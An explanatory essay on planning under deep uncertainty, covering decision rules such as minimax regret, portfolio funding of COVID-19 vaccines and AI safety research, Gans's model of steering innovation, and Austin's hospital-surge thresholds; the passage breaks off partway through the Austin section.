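# Portfolio funding, observable thresholds and reversible interventions under deep uncertainty

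## What deep uncertainty means and how it changes planning

Deep uncertainty is a state in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Researchers use the term mostly for decisions whose consequences are distant or unfamiliar, such as those about flood defence, climate policy, pandemic preparation and the regulation of new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). Analysts in these areas have traditionally made a forecast and then looked for the policy that suits it best. Under deep uncertainty, nobody has a forecast that everyone has reason to trust, so planners look for a robust plan, meaning one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if it is best in none.

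### Causes, chances and values

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the American policy research institute RAND, gives the usual definition of deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when the causal model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes is unknown or disputed.

A bet on a fair die is an example of ordinary risk. Suppose a player wins $5 on a six and loses $1 on any other number. Everyone understands how the throw determines the payment, puts the chance of a six at one in six, and prefers winning to losing. The average result per throw is 1/6 × $5 − 5/6 × $1 = $0, and someone who plays a thousand times will average close to that.

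Suppose a health minister is in the third week of an outbreak of a new respiratory virus. The minister's causal model has a gap, because nobody knows whether people without symptoms pass the virus on. If they do, isolating the sick will not stop it. Doctors have confirmed 1,000 cases and 20 of those patients have died, a fatality rate of 2%. But if nine mild infections went uncounted for each confirmed case, the true rate is 0.2%, and nobody has yet run the blood surveys that would show how many were missed. Even two advisers who agreed on all the facts could disagree about closing schools, since the closure would mostly protect the old and the burden would fall mostly on the young. The minister also has no large set of similar outbreaks to average over.

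Planners sometimes discover a gap in their causal model only after a project is built. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), a textbook of the field, gives the example of the Channel Tunnel. Most forecasts of its passenger numbers did not account for low-cost airlines or for how ferry operators would change their prices. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, its traffic still fell short of the forecasts. Better data on existing cross-Channel travel would have helped little, because the error came from leaving out this competition.

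Not every hard decision involves deep uncertainty. Marchau and colleagues grade uncertainty in four levels. At the first, a single forecast is enough. At the second, planners can attach probabilities to the outcomes. At the third, they can describe a few plausible futures but have no probabilities for them. Deep uncertainty is the fourth level, where planners face many plausible futures or know only that they do not know what could happen. Methods designed for deep uncertainty take time and money, and Marchau and colleagues expect them to be worthwhile when the uncertainty is deep, the system is too complex for expert intuition, and the decision-makers have many policies to choose from.

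### From Knight to the present field

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can estimate the outcome and judge how good the estimate is, but has too few comparable decisions to test either judgment.

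David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, considered what to do in that position in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The book describes what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a young technology cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats his example of the motor car. Its design was easy to alter in 1908, when no one could foresee leaded petrol and polluted air, and is hard to alter now that those harms are known. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo its effects at small cost.

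Croy's main criticism is a good one. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and developers can't decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. Croy concludes that some prediction is unavoidable and that developers should keep some correctable options among those they pursue, which is weaker than requiring every technology to be correctable. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but engage far less with his practical proposals, such as building many small units instead of a few very large ones.

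RAND came to the problem of deep uncertainty through computer models of combat. In a chapter of the textbook by Marchau and colleagues, Robert Lempert recalls that RAND put much effort into these models in the early 1980s. When a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to forecast the war. The voyage would take two months, and everyone knew the forces on both sides. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. Lempert later concluded that the sceptics should have asked whether the models could help the British choose which forces to bring.

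Robust decision making grew out of these debates, but it also draws on a separate RAND method, assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues developed for the US Army after the Cold War. In that method, planners search a written plan for assumptions that would cause it to fail if they proved wrong. They then choose signposts, which are quantities to monitor for signs that the plan no longer fits the situation. Robust decision making, the method of Lempert and colleagues, adds computing power. Analysts run a model through hundreds to millions of scenarios, look for those in which a candidate plan does badly, amend the plan and repeat the process. Even a model that is useless for forecasting can help them find a plan's weaknesses. When Lempert and colleagues applied the method to global sustainable development over the twenty-first century, they found no fixed strategy that was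 robust, so they turned to strategies that change as new information comes in.

The field that formed around this work is called "decision making under deep uncertainty" and has its own scholarly society. Most of its applications are in water and climate planning. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces the field's simulation methods to AI governance researchers.

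### One table, three answers

A small example shows why the choice of decision rule matters. Suppose the health minister has three policies to choose from and considers three futures, a mild, a moderate and a severe outbreak. For now, the minister accepts an adviser's guess that their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. The payoffs are in invented points, and higher is better.

| Policy | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
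|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 60 | 0 | 78 | 0 | 50 |
| Prepare in part | 80 | 70 | 30 | 72 | 30 | 20 |
| Prepare in full | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Expected value is the average payoff weighted by the probabilities. Waiting has the highest expected value of the three options, at 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 78, so a minister who maximizes expected value waits. A minister who looks only at the worst case prepares in full, because the lowest payoff from full preparation is 50, compared with 0 for waiting and 30 for the third option.

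Regret is the gap between what a policy yields in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have yielded:

regret (policy, future) = best payoff in that future − payoff of the policy in that future

The best payoffs in the three futures are 100, 70 and 50. The regrets, or shortfalls from those payoffs, are 20, 0 and 20 for preparing in part; 0, 10 and 50 for waiting; and 50, 20 and 0 for preparing in full. A minister who follows the minimax regret rule, which the statistician L. J. Savage described, chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, and so prepares in part.

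None of the rules is safe to follow blindly. The minister who goes by the worst case would prepare in full even if the chance of a severe outbreak were one in a million. Minimax regret also ignores probability, as Lempert and colleagues note, and the policy it favors can change when an option that none of the three rules would select is added. If a fourth policy, a gamble on a severe outbreak, yielded 0, 0 and 90, the best payoff in the severe future would become 90. The largest regret of preparing in part would then rise to 60, and preparing in full, with a largest regret of 50, would become the minimax regret choice.

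For these reasons, Lempert and colleagues use Savage's measure of regret but not his rule. They call a strategy robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures and under the differing values of the people concerned, and they ask the analyst to report the futures in which it still does badly. Applied to the table, this approach favors partial preparation, but the analyst would also report that a severe outbreak would leave the country 20 points below the best result it could have achieved.

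### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who treat a probability as a measure of someone's belief, will say that the minister's choice implies probabilities even if the minister doesn't state them. Waiting scores 20 points more than partial preparation if the outbreak is mild, 10 fewer if it is moderate and 30 fewer if it is severe. To a Bayesian, waiting therefore makes sense only if 20 × P(mild) is greater than 10 × P(moderate) + 30 × P(severe). A minister who waits is betting that this is true, and it is better to write the odds down so that others can criticise them.

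Knight conceded much of this. He wrote that in a single case it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, and that someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as if the chances were equal. Marchau and colleagues report a more practical worry in the dispute over whether to give probabilities to climate scenarios. Some argue that if experts refuse, non-experts will supply worse numbers.

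Defenders of robust planning can grant that people can always produce a probability, but reply that a choice based on an arbitrary one is fragile. In Knight's example, the urn holds three red balls for every black one. A bettor who doesn't know this and assumes fifty-fifty odds regards an even-money bet on black as fair, but loses an average of 50 cents per dollar bet. The minister's choice is similarly fragile. If the chance of a moderate outbreak stays at 30% and probability shifts from mild to severe, waiting has the highest expected value only until the chance of a severe outbreak reaches 22%. From there up to 54%, partial preparation is best. In the third week, the minister has no evidence that could distinguish a 10% chance of a severe outbreak, at which waiting is best, from a 25% chance, at which partial preparation is.

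Disagreement makes it even harder to assign probabilities. Lempert and colleagues point out that experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, and that each side in a political dispute will choose the probabilities that favour its own position. People who will never agree on the probabilities may still agree on a plan. The table also omits futures that nobody has thought of, and it is hard to see what a probability for those would refer to.

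The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Lempert and colleagues do use probabilities, preferably late in an analysis when few uncertainties remain, and recommend asking how different the numbers would have to be to change the conclusion. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) lists several formal theories in which a decision-maker holds a whole set of probability functions rather than one. The Bayesian is right that every choice implies some weighting; a minister who goes by the worst case acts as though the severe outbreak were certain. The minister may as well use the expected value if no plausible change in the odds would reverse the decision, but if a modest change would, calculating the expected value more carefully will not fix that.

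### Five ways to improve the options

All three rules start from a finished table. Helgeson observes that decision theorists offer limited guidance on where its rows and columns should come from, while applied planners put much of their effort into developing them. The minister may benefit most from devising a better option to add as a row.

Suppose the minister starts small and expands if hospital admissions pass a set number, and that this policy yields 95, 70 and 40. Its expected value is 82, higher than that of waiting, and its largest regret is 10, half that of partial preparation. Only a minister who judges policies by their worst case would still choose a different one. But if admissions rise too late for the expansion to help, the payoff in a severe outbreak could fall to 0, and the policy would then do no better than waiting in expected value or largest regret.

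Five mechanisms for building such policies recur in what follows, and each has a condition that planners can check beforehand.

- Portfolio funding pays for several projects at once because nobody knows which will succeed. The bets have to be independent, since a flaw common to all of them can sink ten projects as easily as one.
- A threshold is the value of a signpost at which an action agreed in advance is due; some authors write "trigger" or "tripwire". This takes a signal that people can see while there is still time to act.
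- Reversible action comes before commitment so that people can choose later, when they know more, an advantage that economists call option value. The step must be one that they can in fact undo, at a cost that is small next to what is at stake.
- A milestone gate lets a project grow only if it has shown specified evidence. For that there must be a test that the project could fail.
- A pivot is a change of strategy made because a signpost or a result shows that the present one no longer serves the goal. It calls for an alternative that somebody has already prepared, and flood planners map such alternatives in advance as adaptive pathways.

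## Funding a portfolio of projects that may fail

In the largest recent example of portfolio funding, governments in 2020 paid for many candidate COVID-19 vaccines, and for factories to make them, before anyone knew whether any would work. The chance that at least one would work depended partly on how likely the candidates were to fail for the same reasons.

### The arithmetic of several bets

Suppose a health ministry can fund six candidate vaccines, each with a 20% chance of success. If the candidates are independent, so that one failure makes no other failure more likely, the chance that all six fail is 0.8⁶, or 26%. The ministry therefore has a 74% chance of at least one vaccine. For n independent candidates that each succeed with probability p, the formula is:

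chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Now suppose all six candidates use the same new technology. It has a 50% chance of working in people, and if it works, each candidate has a 40% chance of success. Each candidate still succeeds 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time, so an official who assessed them one by one would see no difference. But the chance of at least one success drops to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁶) = 48%. The cause is correlated failure, in which several projects fail together because they share a weakness.

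The ministry can recover most of the loss by putting two candidates on each of three such technologies. Each technology then has a 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²) = 32% chance of yielding at least one vaccine, and the chance that at least one of the three does is 1 − 0.68³ = 69%.

| Six candidates with a 20% chance each | At least one success | Three or more successes |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 74% | 10% |
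| Two on each of three technologies | 69% | 12% |
| All on one technology | 48% | 23% |

If the ministry funds candidates on only one technology, its chance of getting a vaccine stays below 50% no matter how many it funds. A seventh candidate on that technology adds 0.9 percentage points, while one with the same 20% chance on an unrelated technology adds about 10. Even an unrelated candidate with a 5% chance would add 2.6 points, so a project that looks poor by itself can be the best addition to a portfolio.

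Diversifying the portfolio makes several successes together less likely, as the last column shows, but the average number of successes stays at 1.2 in every row. A country needs its first vaccine far more than its fourth, so a health ministry should care mainly about the middle column. A funder who needed several successes at once could reasonably prefer the bottom row.

### Operation Warp Speed

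The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 as a partnership between its health and defence departments. Its goal was 300 million doses of vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), officials looked for candidates with promising data from animals or early human trials. Each candidate also had to be able to enter large trials by November 2020, and its maker had to show it could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

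Officials deliberately spread their choices across technologies, which vaccine developers call platforms. They backed six candidates, two on each of three technologies:

- Pfizer/BioNTech and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for cells to make the coronavirus's spike protein.
- Janssen, a part of Johnson & Johnson, and AstraZeneca put similar instructions inside an adenovirus that they had altered so that it could not reproduce.
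- Novavax and Sanofi/GSK injected the spike protein itself, with an ingredient to strengthen the immune response.

Only the protein technology had a record in licensed vaccines, according to GAO. Officials included the other two because developers could adapt them quickly to a new virus.

Vaccine companies normally finish one stage of trials before paying for the next, and put off most spending on factories until they know the vaccine works. Warp Speed paid for much of this work to happen at the same time. This is called at-risk investment, because the money is lost if the vaccine fails. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. A month later, five of the six companies had begun commercial-scale manufacturing, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised only two of the vaccines.

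Those two were the mRNA vaccines, which were about 95% effective in their trials. Americans received the first doses on 14 December 2020, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. The FDA authorised Janssen's vaccine in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. AstraZeneca's vaccine went into wide use in Britain and many other countries, but the FDA never authorised it. Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate theirs after it produced a weak immune response in older adults, and they did not bring it to market in the US. Each of the three technologies therefore produced at least one vaccine authorised in the US, but the protein technology, which had the best record beforehand, was the last to do so.

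Some setbacks affected more than one candidate. Regulators linked both adenovirus vaccines, AstraZeneca's and Janssen's, to the same rare clotting disorder, and in 2022 the FDA restricted the use of Janssen's for that reason. Both were also made at a Baltimore factory run by the contractor Emergent BioSolutions, where in early 2021 material from AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated a batch of Janssen's large enough for about 15 million doses.

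The six vaccines shared other weaknesses. All of them trained the immune system to recognise the spike protein, so none would have worked if that had been the wrong target. The companies also competed for supplies such as chemicals and glass vials, and funding three different technologies could not prevent shortages of these. GAO heard from one vaccine plant that items which used to ship within a week were taking 4 to 12 weeks. By the end of January 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they were due to deliver by the end of March.

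In October 2020, McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues assessed the choice of candidates using what people knew at the time. For *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, a paper from the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, they interviewed 16 vaccine experts about each technology's chances and about how far one candidate's failure should lower hopes for others of its kind. They then simulated the world's vaccine projects 30,000 times. In 21% of the runs, none of Warp Speed's six candidates won full approval by September 2023. The figure was 33% for the five candidates backed by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development.

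McDonnell and colleagues also assembled a better portfolio of six candidates. They started with the candidate that succeeded most often, then repeatedly added the one that succeeded most often in the runs where all those already chosen had failed. All six failed in only 14% of runs. The first candidate chosen was from Sinovac, a Chinese company that Warp Speed could not have backed for political reasons.

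These estimates depended heavily on the experts' guesses. When the modellers lowered every chance of success by one standard deviation and lengthened the timelines, Warp Speed's chance of at least one approval dropped from 79% to about 55%. The opposite changes raised it above 98%. That range is far wider than the seven points a better choice of candidates would have added. The experts also underestimated the vaccines, expecting the first ones to be about 61% effective on average. But all five who gave a view on adenovirus vaccines correctly predicted that the candidates' outcomes would be closely correlated, as the clotting disorder later showed.

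### How much to build before the results are in

Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, economists who had advised governments and international bodies on vaccine purchases during 2020, asked how large such a portfolio should be in *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021). In their model, a vaccine succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at four levels: vaccines against this virus in general, the technology, the subtype of the technology, and the individual candidate. Its chance of success is the product of the probabilities of avoiding a problem at each level. In August 2020 they put these at 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 for a killed-virus vaccine already in large trials, which gives 29%. They gave an equally advanced mRNA vaccine 0.6 for its technology, because no regulator had yet approved an mRNA vaccine, which lowered its chance to 22%.

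The more two vaccine candidates have in common, the more ways they can fail together, so the model treats vaccines of the same type as more closely correlated than vaccines of different types. This affects the order in which a buyer should choose them. Ahuja and colleagues ranked candidates by how much each added to the chance of at least one success. A killed-virus vaccine came first, an adenovirus vaccine second and an mRNA vaccine third. The mRNA vaccine added 10 percentage points. A second killed-virus vaccine came fourth and added only 7, although it was more likely to succeed than the mRNA vaccine. Ten candidates gave an 82% chance of at least one success. Another 20 raised it only to 89%, because the model assumed a 10% chance that no vaccine against the virus would work.

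A buyer must also decide how much factory capacity to install for each candidate. The number of months needed to vaccinate a population is the population's size divided by the monthly supply of courses, where a course is all the doses one person needs. If doubling the supply cuts the time from 12 months to 6, doubling it again saves only 3 more. Each increase in capacity for one vaccine therefore saves less time than the last, which is another reason to spread the money over more candidates. Under the model, the recommended portfolio for the United States had 27 candidates and capacity for 462 million courses a month, more than one for every resident. The recommended capacity was this large because only about a fifth of it was expected to belong to vaccines that worked.

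Ahuja and colleagues estimated the value of following the advice by comparing it with what governments and companies actually did. They looked at capacity for vaccines that had succeeded by early 2021, and assumed a higher price for capacity than in the model's standard case because worldwide demand would have pushed costs up.

| | Annual at-risk capacity, billion courses | 70% of people vaccinated by | Benefit compared with no at-risk capacity |
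|---|---|---|---|
| US, recommended | 1.05 | March 2021 | $557 billion |
| US, actual | 0.45 | July 2021 | $390 billion |
| World, recommended | 7.12 | October 2021 | $2,749 billion |
| World, actual | 3.75 | June 2022 | $1,606 billion |

The recommended capacity would have been worth $1.14 trillion more to the world than the actual capacity, and $167 billion more to the United States. These are projections from early 2021, and the world figure depends on whether manufacturers could have expanded fast enough. Many in the industry thought they could not. Ahuja and colleagues replied that capacity at the end of 2020 had exceeded early forecasts, and advised governments to stockpile inputs such as bioreactors before the next pandemic. They had also assumed that treatments and other measures would halve the pandemic's harm by the time vaccines arrived. By their own account this was too optimistic,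 and it made the estimate too low.

They also acknowledged a more basic doubt about their model, which had predicted several failures. By January 2021, only one vaccine with substantial funding had definitely failed. Australia had staked $1 billion on that vaccine, developed by the University of Queensland, which caused false positives in HIV tests. They wrote that the world might have been lucky, or that they might have underestimated the chance of success or the correlation between the vaccines' outcomes. One pandemic isn't enough to tell which, because good candidates would be expected to produce a run of successes, but so would closely correlated ones in a lucky year. In the six-vaccine example, three or more succeed 23% of the time when all share a technology and 10% of the time when they are independent.

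The error would have changed the recommended capacity more than the number of candidates. When Ahuja and colleagues halved each candidate's own chance of failure, the recommended US capacity fell by 27%, but the number of candidates only fell from 27 to 25. When they made vaccines of the same subtype more closely correlated, capacity fell by 12% and the number of candidates rose to 30. A buyer who spent half the recommended budget would still have obtained about $109 of the $137 benefit per person worldwide. The advice to back many candidates is therefore more reliable than the advice on how much capacity to buy.

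### Paying for costs or for results

Companies would not have built this capacity without help. Ahuja and colleagues cite an estimate that raising the world's vaccine supply from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year was worth $1.75 trillion to society but would bring manufacturers only about $30 billion in revenue. A government can encourage companies to build more capacity in two ways. With push funding, it pays a company's costs up front, whether or not the vaccine works. With pull funding, it promises to buy the vaccine at a set price, but only if it works.

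Ahuja and colleagues show that pull funding can cost the public more than push funding, even though the public pays only for successes. Suppose capacity costs $4 per dose to build, and one company has a 20% chance of success while another has a 5% chance. Push funding costs the government $4 per dose for each company. Under pull funding, the stronger company needs a price of $20 to break even, because 20% of $20 is $4, and the weaker one needs $80. If the government cannot tell them apart, it has to offer both $80. Its expected payment per dose of capacity is then $16 to the stronger company and $4 to the weaker, or $20 in total, compared with $8 under push funding. The extra $12 is expected profit for the stronger company.

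Pull funding becomes more expensive as the portfolio gets broader, because the price offered for every candidate has to be high enough to make the least promising one worth developing. A government that wanted only the front-runner could offer a lower price.

But pure push funding also encourages waste. A company that is sure of being paid has little reason to hurry or keep costs down, and one with no real prospects may apply anyway. Ahuja and colleagues therefore advised governments to pay about 85% of costs up front and add a bonus for courses delivered soon after approval. For a worldwide portfolio of 18 candidates, they estimated $238 billion in push funding and an expected $112 billion in bonuses. Shifting more of the money to pull funding raised the expected total from $350 billion to $418 billion.

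Most contracts that governments signed in 2020 were closer to push funding, though they lacked a strong bonus for speed. The main exception was Pfizer, which accepted only a promise from the US government to buy its vaccine and built its factories at its own risk. It was among the first two companies to win authorisation, so pull funding evidently can work for a rich company with a strong candidate. However, Pfizer did not build enough capacity to supply the world in 2021, and smaller companies could not have carried the risk.

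The case for push funding also depends on the buyer knowing what it is paying for. A government can check whether a factory exists and estimate what it should cost, but it has a harder time judging which lines of early research deserve money. For such research, Ahuja and colleagues see more merit in pull funding, which attracts only those who believe they can succeed.

### Vaccine portfolios since the pandemic

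CEPI now spreads its money over diseases as well as technologies. It funds vaccines against Lassa fever, Nipah virus, Rift Valley fever and the coronavirus disease MERS, among others, because nobody knows which virus will cause the next epidemic. Its Lassa and Nipah projects use different viral vectors, and it also pays for work on mRNA and protein vaccines. CEPI funds several technologies partly so that developers can gain experience with each on known viruses and then quickly adapt one to an unknown virus.

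In the United States, by contrast, the health department announced in August 2025 that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that mRNA vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to other vaccine technologies. In the opinion piece *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Madad called the decision a reversal of scientific progress that puts millions of lives at risk.

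In the example of the six vaccines, the ministry could drop one of the three technologies. If it cancels that technology's two candidates and saves the money, its chance of at least one vaccine falls from 69% to 54%. If it moves the two to the remaining technologies, so that each has three, the chance falls only to 63%, so reinvestment makes up for much of the loss.

A funder should accept that loss if it has learned that the technology is a poor bet. Kennedy's reason does not show that mRNA is a poor bet for pandemics. Protection against infection did fade within months of an mRNA dose, but mRNA is attractive in a pandemic mainly because developers can have a candidate ready quickly. The first two Covid-19 vaccines that the FDA authorised in 2020 were both mRNA vaccines.

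Other funders can fill some of the gap. In May 2025 the US health department cancelled its support for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against H5 bird flu. That December CEPI agreed to provide up to $54.3 million for a late-stage trial of the vaccine, which kept it in the world's portfolio. This is an argument for having several independent funders, because a single funder's change of mind can also cause correlated failures.

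### Grants for AI safety research

Funders of AI safety research spread their money in a similar way. In February 2025, Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until that November, opened a $40 million call for technical research in 21 areas, ranging from attempts to break AI models' safeguards to methods for interpreting their internal workings. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The fund began with £15 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, and the institute had chosen a first group of 60 projects in eight countries.

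Grants of this size allow many more projects than Warp Speed's six, but 60 projects may not be 60 independent chances of success. Many may rely on the same assumption, such as that a method that works on today's models will still work on much more capable ones. If that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, a portfolio built entirely on it has at most a 50% chance of producing something useful, however many topics it covers. Projects may also depend on access to models from the same few companies. A funder could check for such overlaps by listing the assumptions that would make each grant worthless if false, then counting how many grants share each one. Assumption-based planning does something similar for a single plan.

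Safety research also differs from vaccine development in how many successes it may need. One good vaccine can end the search, but a developer of advanced AI may need separate methods for training a model to behave well, detecting when it does not, and limiting the damage. Suppose a funder backs two independent projects on each of three such problems, each project with a 20% chance of success. The chance of solving any given problem is 36%, but the chance of solving all three is 0.36³, or about 5%. Spreading money thinly across the problems is fine if solving any one would do a lot of good, but if all of them must be solved, a thin spread will probably fail and the funder needs to back several projects on each.

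Nearly all of this money is push funding, since a grant pays for work whether or not it succeeds. A prize needs a test of success that both sides accept, as the FDA's decision was for vaccines. No one has an agreed test for whether a method will keep a future AI system safe, so prizes are hard to use here, although the argument Ahuja and colleagues make for pull funding in early research would seem to favour them. Prizes may suit narrower problems, such as a mathematical conjecture or a measurable improvement in detecting deception. For most of the rest, funders have little choice but to pay for the work and judge it as it progresses.

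### Whether a small donor should diversify

Members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, have often argued that a donor with $1,000 should give it all to the single best option. Suppose a dollar does 5 units of good at one charity and 4 at another. Every dollar the donor moves from the first to the second loses a unit of good, so the first should get all the money. A large funder such as Coefficient Giving has to spread its money because its grants use up the best opportunities, and the next dollar to the first charity may soon do less than 4 units of good. A gift of $1,000 is too small to have that effect.

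Uncertainty alone does not refute this argument. If the 5 and the 4 are averages over many possible outcomes, a donor who wants to do the most good on average should still choose the 5. Splitting the gift would make an individual donor's results less variable, but that does not benefit the people the donor wants to help.

*Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the assumption that donors have such averages. Under deep uncertainty, a donor may have no good reason to prefer one set of probabilities to another, or may not know how to weigh human welfare against animal welfare. Each option might then look harmful on some view the donor finds plausible. The post recommends looking for a portfolio that is better than giving nothing on every one of those views. Its example combines work on global poverty, farmed animals and wild animals.

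In a simpler case with invented numbers, a dollar spent on saving human lives does 6 units of good for people but 0 to 4 units of harm to farmed animals, because people who live longer eat more meat. A dollar spent on a farm welfare campaign does 5 to 10 units of good for animals but may do up to 1 unit of harm to people by raising food prices. Either option alone could leave one group worse off. Spending a dollar on each does a net good of at least 5 units for people and 1 for animals.

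Nicolas, a commenter on the post, raised the strong objection that a donor who can add up the units for people and animals doesn't need a portfolio. In the example, the worst-case total per dollar is 6 − 4 = 2 for saving lives, 5 − 1 = 4 for the campaign, and 3 for an even split, so a cautious donor should put everything into the campaign. In general, a portfolio's worst-case total can't exceed the highest worst-case total among its parts, because it is a weighted average of them.

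The post's author accepted the point for donors who can put both kinds of good on one scale, but replied that some cannot, and added that the worst cases may not occur together. Suppose one project yields −1 per dollar if some theory is true and 2 if it is false, while another does the reverse. Each could do harm, but a dollar to each yields exactly 1 in total either way. In a real example from the post, a campaign that raises the price of fish may lead people to eat more chicken, and one that raises the price of chicken may lead them to eat more fish, but running both campaigns could reduce consumption of both.

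A donor who judges options by regret, the shortfall from the best choice in each future, also has a reason to split their money between grants. If one grant yields 10 units in one future and nothing in another, and a second grant yields nothing in the first future and 8 in the other, funding only the first grant risks a regret of 8 and funding only the second risks 10. Giving half to each reduces the largest possible regret to 5. But this is a benefit only if the donor's own regret is the right thing to minimize. If thousands of donors each choose one of the two grants, their combined giving is already split between them.

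The argument for giving to a single project holds for a small donor who can rank the options, provided the ranking accounts for what everyone else funds. If six projects already rest on one technology, they could all fail together, so the best use of a small gift may be a less promising project that uses a different one. The donor then funds only one project but still makes the world's portfolio more diverse. Splitting donations to hedge makes sense mainly for donors who cannot compare the goods at stake, or who can find two projects whose risks offset each other.

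### When doubling down beats diversifying

Spreading research evenly is not always best, even for a government with a large budget. The economist Joshua Gans wrote *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) in response to proposals that governments should steer AI research towards safer paths at an early stage. The paper examines a choice between two competing technologies, either of which may turn out to be harmful. It shows that when one proves harmful, it can be better to put more research into that technology instead of shifting research to the other, as many people would expect.

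In each of the model's two periods, scientists divide their effort between technologies A and B. A success raises a technology's value by a fixed amount, Δ. Each technology has a probability μ of causing harm of size δ, and people can discover the harm only by using the technology. Gans assumes that δ lies between Δ and 2Δ, so a harmful technology is worth using only if it has advanced twice.

Suppose a success is worth 10 and the harm costs 12. In the first period only A advances, people use it, and it proves harmful. Its net value is 10 − 12 = −2, so they should stop using it unless it improves. If A advances again, its net value becomes 20 − 12 = 8. If B advances instead, it will be worth 10 less its expected harm. With a 30% chance of harm, that is 10 − 0.3 × 12 = 6.4, so most of the research should go to A, even though A is the technology known to be harmful. With a 10% chance of harm,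 B is worth 8.8, and most of the research should go to B. In general, the planner should favour A when

μ > (δ − Δ) / δ

which in this example means a chance of harm above 17%. An untested alternative is not a safe one, and it is also a step behind.

Even with this result, the model supports funding both technologies. In the first period, when nobody knows which technology is harmful, the best division of research is an even one. In the second, the planner puts more research into one technology but still some into the other, because the first few scientists working on either add the most. Gans also finds that when scientists are free to choose, too many join the leading technology, because they go where the average reward is highest and ignore how little one more person adds to a crowded field.

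Whether a harmful technology can be improved also affects how a government should regulate it. In the model, banning research on the technology always does worse than banning its use, because people may keep using the harmful version if only research is banned. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use, since it lets people use the technology again if it improves enough that its benefits outweigh the harm.

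These conclusions depend on people being able to survive and measure the harm, and on Gans's assumption that two advances are always worth more than the harm. If the harm were 25 instead of 12, a second advance would leave A at −5, and further research on A would be wasted unless the research reduced the harm itself. The model also assumes that people can learn about harm by using a technology for a whole period and then abandon it. The case for doubling down would not apply to an AI system whose faults could cause a catastrophe on first use, or to one that people could not withdraw afterwards.

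## Setting thresholds on things that can be observed

Many harms, unlike those in Gans's model, have warning signs before they occur. The health minister who planned to expand when hospital admissions passed a set number relied on such a sign, and the plan's success depended on how the minister chose that number.

To design a threshold, planners choose the harm they want to avoid, look for a signpost that changes before the harm occurs, and set the value at which they will act. They also decide what action to take and who orders it, and write a separate rule for standing down. Austin, Texas, whose metropolitan area has about 2.2 million people, worked through these decisions in the spring of 2020, and its modellers published their reasoning.

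### Choosing the harm and the signpost

Austin's mayor and the head of its county government wanted to know when to issue and lift stay-at-home orders. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version of the answer, which aimed to minimize days of lockdown while preventing a surge of patients that hospitals could not treat.

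That is a different aim from preventing deaths. Duque and colleagues projected 2,929 deaths by September 2021 under their best thresholds, compared with 81 if the city stayed locked down for the whole year and a half. They projected 2,957 if it reopened in May 2020 and never locked down again, but that figure leaves out extra deaths among some 23,000 patients who would have gone without critical care. The modellers said they had not designed the strategy to minimize deaths, which would have required much lower thresholds and far longer lockdowns.

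The harm also has to be specific. In June 2020 Austin's hospitals estimated that they had 1,500 beds for COVID-19 patients, including 331 in intensive care. About 30% of hospitalized patients needed intensive care, so the intensive care beds would fill when about 1,100 patients were in hospital, with some 400 ordinary beds still empty. Yang, Sürer and colleagues therefore built the second version of the alert system around intensive care (*Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, 2021). When they chose thresholds to protect total beds instead, intensive care overflowed in 20% of their simulations.

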